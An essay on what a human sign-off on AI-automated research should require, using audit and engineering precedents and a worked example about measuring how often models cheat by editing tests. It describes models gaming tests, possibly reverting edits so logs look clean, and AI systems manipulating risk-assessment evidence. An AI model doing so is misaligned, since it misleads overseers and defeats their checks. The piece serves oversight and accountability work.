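There is some evidence of this in other fields. Budzyń and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload might explain some of the drop.

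The evidence on pilots is more mixed. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well, but many struggled with the mental tasks that automation usually handled, such as tracking the aircraft's position or recognising an instrument failure. Pilots who paid close attention while the automation was flying seemed to keep more of these mental skills.

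Signing off on research mostly takes that kind of thinking, so the pilots' results are worrying. They also suggest that people can stay competent without doing everything by hand. The computer scientists who simplified the spanning tree proof probably understood the problem better by the end. A researcher who skims 20 reports and approves them doesn't get that practice.

The loss may be worse for people at the start of their careers. OpenAI's agents now finish alone nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours, the sort of work a supervisor might once have given to a new researcher. A laboratory can save money for years by giving such tasks to agents while its experienced staff can still spot a bad experiment, but it will have a harder time replacing those staff when they retire.

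## What should a sign-off on automated research require?

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a new training method makes AI models cheat less. A model asked to repair a broken program sometimes cheats by editing the tests the program fails instead of fixing the program. AI agents design a study and run models trained by the old and new methods 50,000 times each. Another AI system reads the log of each run and classifies the run as honest or cheating. The agents report cheating in 4% of runs with the old method and 2% with the new one. The laboratory wants to use the new method on its next model, but a researcher has to sign the finding first.

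Reading all 100,000 logs at 20 minutes each would take one person almost 17 years. The laboratory could instead base its sign-off requirements on the rules for engineers, auditors and chief executives.

| Part of the sign-off | Closest precedent | What it could mean for the cheating study |
|---|---|---|
| A stated scope | The note under a partial engineering seal | The finding covers these repair tasks and this model, and no others |
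| A record of involvement from the start | North Carolina's rule on responsible charge | Dated notes show that the signer approved the definition of cheating before the agents ran anything |
| Personal review of the decisive judgements | The records an engagement partner must read | The signer reads how the agents defined cheating, which runs they left out and how they added up the results |
| Tested controls | The officers' yearly evaluation of internal controls | Someone checks that the classifier catches known cheating and that the agents can't alter the logs |
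| An independent second reviewer | The engagement quality review | A researcher from outside the project looks for other explanations of the result |
| Power and time to refuse | An engineer's right to withhold the seal | The laboratory can't use the method without the signature, and the signer has two weeks to decide |
| Outside inspection, with penalties | State licensing boards and PCAOB inspectors | An outsider sometimes picks a signed finding and asks to see the file |

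A statement of scope is the easiest of these to add. At Enron, people relied on signatures without knowing what the signers had checked. A researcher could avoid this problem by writing, "I read 150 logs and the code that added up the results. I did not check the code that trained the models."

The record has to begin before there are any results, because agents can easily repeat an analysis until it gives an interesting answer. Suppose the new method does nothing, and the agents try 20 definitions of cheating, each with a 5% chance of showing a difference by luck. If those chances are independent, at least one definition will show a difference 64% of the time. Someone who first saw the study at the end might see only the definitions that showed a difference. Medical researchers register their trials in advance for much the same reason, so this requirement should be easy to adapt to automated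 research.

Signers also need an option between signing and refusing. An auditor can give a qualified opinion, and in the same way a researcher could sign off on a finding for short programs but not for long ones. Without that option, a signer with one limited doubt has to block the whole project or keep quiet.

### How many logs should the signer read?

The signer can start as an auditor would, by working out how large an error would have to be to matter. The classifier found cheating in 1,000 of the new model's 50,000 runs, or 2%. If it missed another 1,000 and made no mistakes on the old model's runs, the true rate is 4% for both models and the new method has no effect. Those 1,000 missed runs would be 1% of all the logs.

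If 1% of the runs are flawed, a log chosen at random has a 99% chance of being sound, and the chance that *n* logs are all sound is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one flawed run, the signer needs that number to fall to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

The signer therefore has to read 299 logs, which takes about 100 hours.

| Flawed runs among 100,000 | Logs to read for a 95% chance of seeing one | Time at 20 minutes each |
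|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1%) | 299 | 100 hours |
| 100 (0.1%) | 2,995 | 1,000 hours |
| 1 | 95,000 | 16 years |

The signer has little reason to spend 1,000 hours looking for the rarer flaw. A hundred missed cheats would raise the new model's rate from 2% to 2.2% at most, and the method would still look good.

The signer can also save time by sampling only the 49,000 runs by the new model that the classifier called honest, because all the dangerous mistakes are among them. If 1,000 of those runs (about 2%) involved cheating, 146 logs are enough. Reading them takes 49 hours, about half as long as reading a random sample of all the runs.

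Random sampling works only if the flaws are spread over many logs. Suppose every classification is right, but the agent that added them up left out 1,000 cheating runs by the new model because their files had unusual names. That mistake appears in a single log, which a random sample of 299 has about a 0.3% chance of including and a sample of 2,995 about a 3% chance. Someone who asks where the 2% came from would go straight to that log and could read it in 20 minutes. The sign-off therefore needs a personal review of the decisive steps, however many logs are sampled.

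Sampling also fails if the signer can't recognise a flawed run. If the signer would notice only half of them, the sample in the first row of the table doubles to about 600 logs. If the new model edits the tests and then changes them back before the log saves the files, all 100,000 logs could look perfect. Anthropic acknowledges a similar danger in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, Anthropic wants developers to consider whether those systems manipulated the evidence.

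Testing the controls can help find flaws that reading misses. The laboratory could plant 50 known cheats of the kind each model tends to attempt. If the classifier catches 40 of the 50 for both models, the true rates are probably about 5% and 2.5%, and the method still halves cheating. If it catches 40 of the old model's cheats but only 20 of the new model's, both true rates are about 5%, and the new method has only made cheating harder to detect. Planted cheats test only for tricks that somebody thought of, so the laboratory should also record some runs with separate software that the agents can't reach.

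### What research doesn't have

Researchers don't need a licence, so no board can take one away. The federal rules on research misconduct cover fabrication, falsification and plagiarism in government-funded work, and they exclude honest error. A researcher who signed the cheating study without reading it, but sincerely believed it was right, would probably not have broken these rules. An employer can still dismiss a careless signer or stop them from signing, but it has little reason to if it wanted the signature.

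The lack of an agreed standard is a bigger problem. Audit partners have rules about what to read, but there is no comparable rule for how many logs a researcher should read or whether the signer must be able to follow the whole argument. Without one, it is hard to show that anybody fell short. Anthropic wants outsiders to comment on its risk reports, but writes in its policy that there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for this. It would be much easier to agree on a standard for one common kind of study, such as counting how often a model misbehaves, than for research in general.

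Nor does any inspector have a right to see the file. The most obvious American candidate is the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards (CAISI). But PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that a White House office wanted the centre's officials to report to it informally, which raised concerns about their independence. An inspector who answers to politicians might go easy on a company those politicians favour or be hard on one they dislike.

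### Who approves a risk report at Anthropic

AI companies already sign off on something close to automated research when they publish assessments of how dangerous their models are. Under Anthropic's policy, its experts draft a risk report every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then decide whether the report is adequate and approve any development or release plans that depend on it.

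Both therefore work for the company whose models they judge. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board, normally learn of the decision afterwards. The company needs their approval only if it relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk its competitors already create.

The policy does more than Enron did to keep problems from going unreported. At least 200 employees receive the full report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. An employee who noticed that the cheating study had left out 1,000 runs would have somewhere to report it. But they would have to read far enough into the report to notice, and Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August 2026 report ran to 186 pages.

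Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had an AI among its reviewers. It includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of whether its models might secretly cause harm. Claude may well find errors that people miss, and asking it takes little effort. But it can't serve as the independent reviewer of a document about whether models like it are trustworthy.

An outside review is required if the Trust asks for one. It is also required if a report covers a model that has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that readers couldn't judge the conclusions. Anthropic chooses the reviewers with the Trust's approval, and they must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationships with anyone there.

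### What an outside reader found

The best evidence that an outside reader helps comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that for an earlier METR review, in October, they saw only Anthropic's internal report, and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

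METR's study of AI-accelerated research was much more thorough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was quite uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

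Anthropic sets its threshold for dramatic acceleration at a doubling of the rate of progress that is plausibly due to AI doing the research. In August the public version of its report said that AI was speeding up the company's work, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

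METR therefore found that the public report understated the acceleration, although it did not accuse Anthropic of giving a false number. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers who had only the public report could not have noticed the difference between the two versions.

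Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to describe the redactions and publish its main conclusions. The PCAOB can inspect an audit firm's files, but no one has the power to inspect METR's.

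Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't independent enough to be one. Some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, and points out that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR.

METR has one advantage over an audit firm in that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies give it access and free use of their models. Andersen stood to lose large fees if it upset Enron, whereas METR stands to lose its access if it upsets a company. METR published an unwelcome finding in November, which is some evidence against the view Gyges expressed in September. But METR still has no authority to block a risk report, because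 the chief executive can approve it even if METR publicly disagrees.

### The assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published two months later, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms looked much more restrictive than the promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

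Each assessor examines a limited subject. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the systems that control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. METR will begin with one very large training run.

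An assessment with a limited subject is clear about what it covers, but it can leave out the place where something goes wrong, as the review of the Florida bridge did. METR might find nothing wrong with the run it examines, while a later run teaches a model to cheat. Assessors can reduce this risk by publishing what they couldn't examine, as Apollo plans to do.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms for publishing its results. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. If an employee tells the assessors something important, the assessors can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it another way. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo may say so.

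This rule makes it harder for an assessor to publish a misunderstanding or a rumour. It also makes conversations less useful, because if an engineer says the agents sometimes lose logs, the assessors may have to find the missing logs themselves before they can tell anyone. Still, if the assessors publicly noted that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, other people would at least know what to ask about.

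### The White House deadlines

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as self-regulation built on independent audits and internal controls. The accord originally had no dates.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists commitments the companies made in December. By 31 December 2026, each company should have an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, an outside auditor, and a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it should aim for an independent board committee to have met to review whether it is complying.

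The dates make it easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but not whether the auditor has done anything useful. The pledges are voluntary, and the companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish. An auditor hired on 31 December would start a month before the company's own minimum standards were due, so it could spend that month learning how the company works but would have little to audit against.

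### Penalties for false statements

Two state laws go further by punishing false statements. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars the largest AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 exempts a statement made in good faith if it was also reasonable in the circumstances. An honest belief is therefore not enough, and the standard is close to negligence. If a company announced that its new training method had halved cheating, and nobody had asked how the agents reached the 2%, the company might have trouble showing that its claim was reasonable. (The claim would also have to concern a catastrophic risk, which cheating on coding tests may not.)

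New York's RAISE Act is similar. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced penalties for false statements of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It was due to take effect in January 2027.

Both laws penalise the company and don't require a named person to certify anything. The fines are also small for the largest developers. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history*, so a $1 million fine would be about $1 of every $81,300 raised. The investigation and publicity would probably harm the company more than the fine.

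### What changes when the company is listed

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). To sell them, the company had to file a long description of its business and risks with the SEC. In an early version, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. On 6 November, Cotra quoted that wording and argued from METR's report that the company had already crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment.

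Four days later, Anthropic amended the filing to state that it had met the threshold. It said it had based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this, because it counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

The company had moved from "not yet" to "met" in about three months. METR's report had come out only five days before the amendment, so it may have had more influence than securities law. But the law gave Anthropic good reason to be careful. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in such a sale can sue if the filing contained a material falsehood or omission. The company is liable however careful it was. The directors and the officers who signed can avoid liability only by showing that they had reasonable grounds to believe the filing was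 accurate, normally after a reasonable investigation. The banks that sell the shares face similar liability, so they also have reason to ask questions.

If the amendment means that Anthropic's models now count as having crossed the threshold, the company's own policy requires it to send its next heavily redacted risk report to an outside reviewer. Anthropic could argue that its current models haven't crossed the threshold, because the filing refers to future ones. That would be an odd reason to avoid a review, especially as the company is already giving METR more access than the policy requires.

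Anthropic's chief executive and finance chief must now certify its quarterly and annual reports, including the statements about disclosure controls. If the researcher refused to sign the cheating study, and the result affected what the company had to tell investors, those controls should ensure that the chief executive learns of the refusal before the next report.

The certificates cover only what goes into those reports, though. If the company described the cheating study in its annual report, the officers would be certifying that the description was true as far as they knew, but they would not be certifying a study published only in a risk report or on the company's website. Investors could still sue over a deliberate or reckless falsehood there, but they would have to show that it affected the value of their shares. Someone harmed by a dangerous model who owned no shares would get no help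 from these rules.

A listing can also make a company's statements less informative, because lawyers who fear a lawsuit tend to prefer statements that something "may" happen, which are hard to prove false. The early filing's warning about the threshold was worded this way, and it gave investors less information than METR's estimate did.

### Cost, delay and box-ticking

Checking the cheating study properly would take one person about two weeks, with 49 hours to read 146 logs and perhaps another 30 for the decisive steps and the planted cheats. If agents produced 100 findings a week, a laboratory would need 200 people working full-time to check them all this way, which would remove much of the benefit of using agents.

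Automated research should require a signature only when something important depends on the result. Engineers don't seal every sketch, and NiSource listed the kinds of gas work that need a seal. A laboratory could list a few decisions that call for a signature, such as releasing a model, changing how it trains the next one or telling the public that a model is safe. If 5 of the 100 findings affect one of those decisions, 10 people can check them. The other 95 can remain unsigned as long as everyone knows they are unsigned.

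Outside assessment costs more. METR worked about 1,100 hours over eleven weeks at Anthropic. A company that has just raised $81.3 billion can easily afford that, but a university group can't. Small groups could instead check each other's studies, much as academics already review papers, if somebody paid for their time.

Delay is a harder objection, because a laboratory that waits may lose its lead to one that doesn't. Starting early helps, because a signer who approved the definition of cheating at the outset has less to learn at the end, and a second reviewer can test the classifier while the agents are still running the study. But the rule is meant to cause some delay, because a review that arrives after the model is in use can't stop a bad decision the way an audit's second reviewer can. Anthropic's policy gives outside reviewers 30 days to comment and doesn't yet require them to finish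 before the board and the Trust consider the report.

The most serious objection is that people will fill in the forms without doing the work. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it has followed its own policy, but the review covers procedure, not whether the conclusions were right. BF Borgers faked its approvals, so it would have passed a check of that kind.

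AI makes this worse, because an agent can write a year of dated notes, review comments and replies in a few minutes. So the most important records should come from software that neither the agents nor the signer can edit, such as a system that records which logs the signer opened and for how long. Even those records can't prove that the signer read the logs.

An inspector could learn more by talking to the signer for an hour. They could pick three of the logs the signer claims to have read and ask what happened in them, or ask which result would have made the signer refuse to sign. They could also count how many findings each person signed, as the PCAOB did with audits at BF Borgers. Someone who signed 40 findings like the cheating study in a month would have had about four working hours for each.
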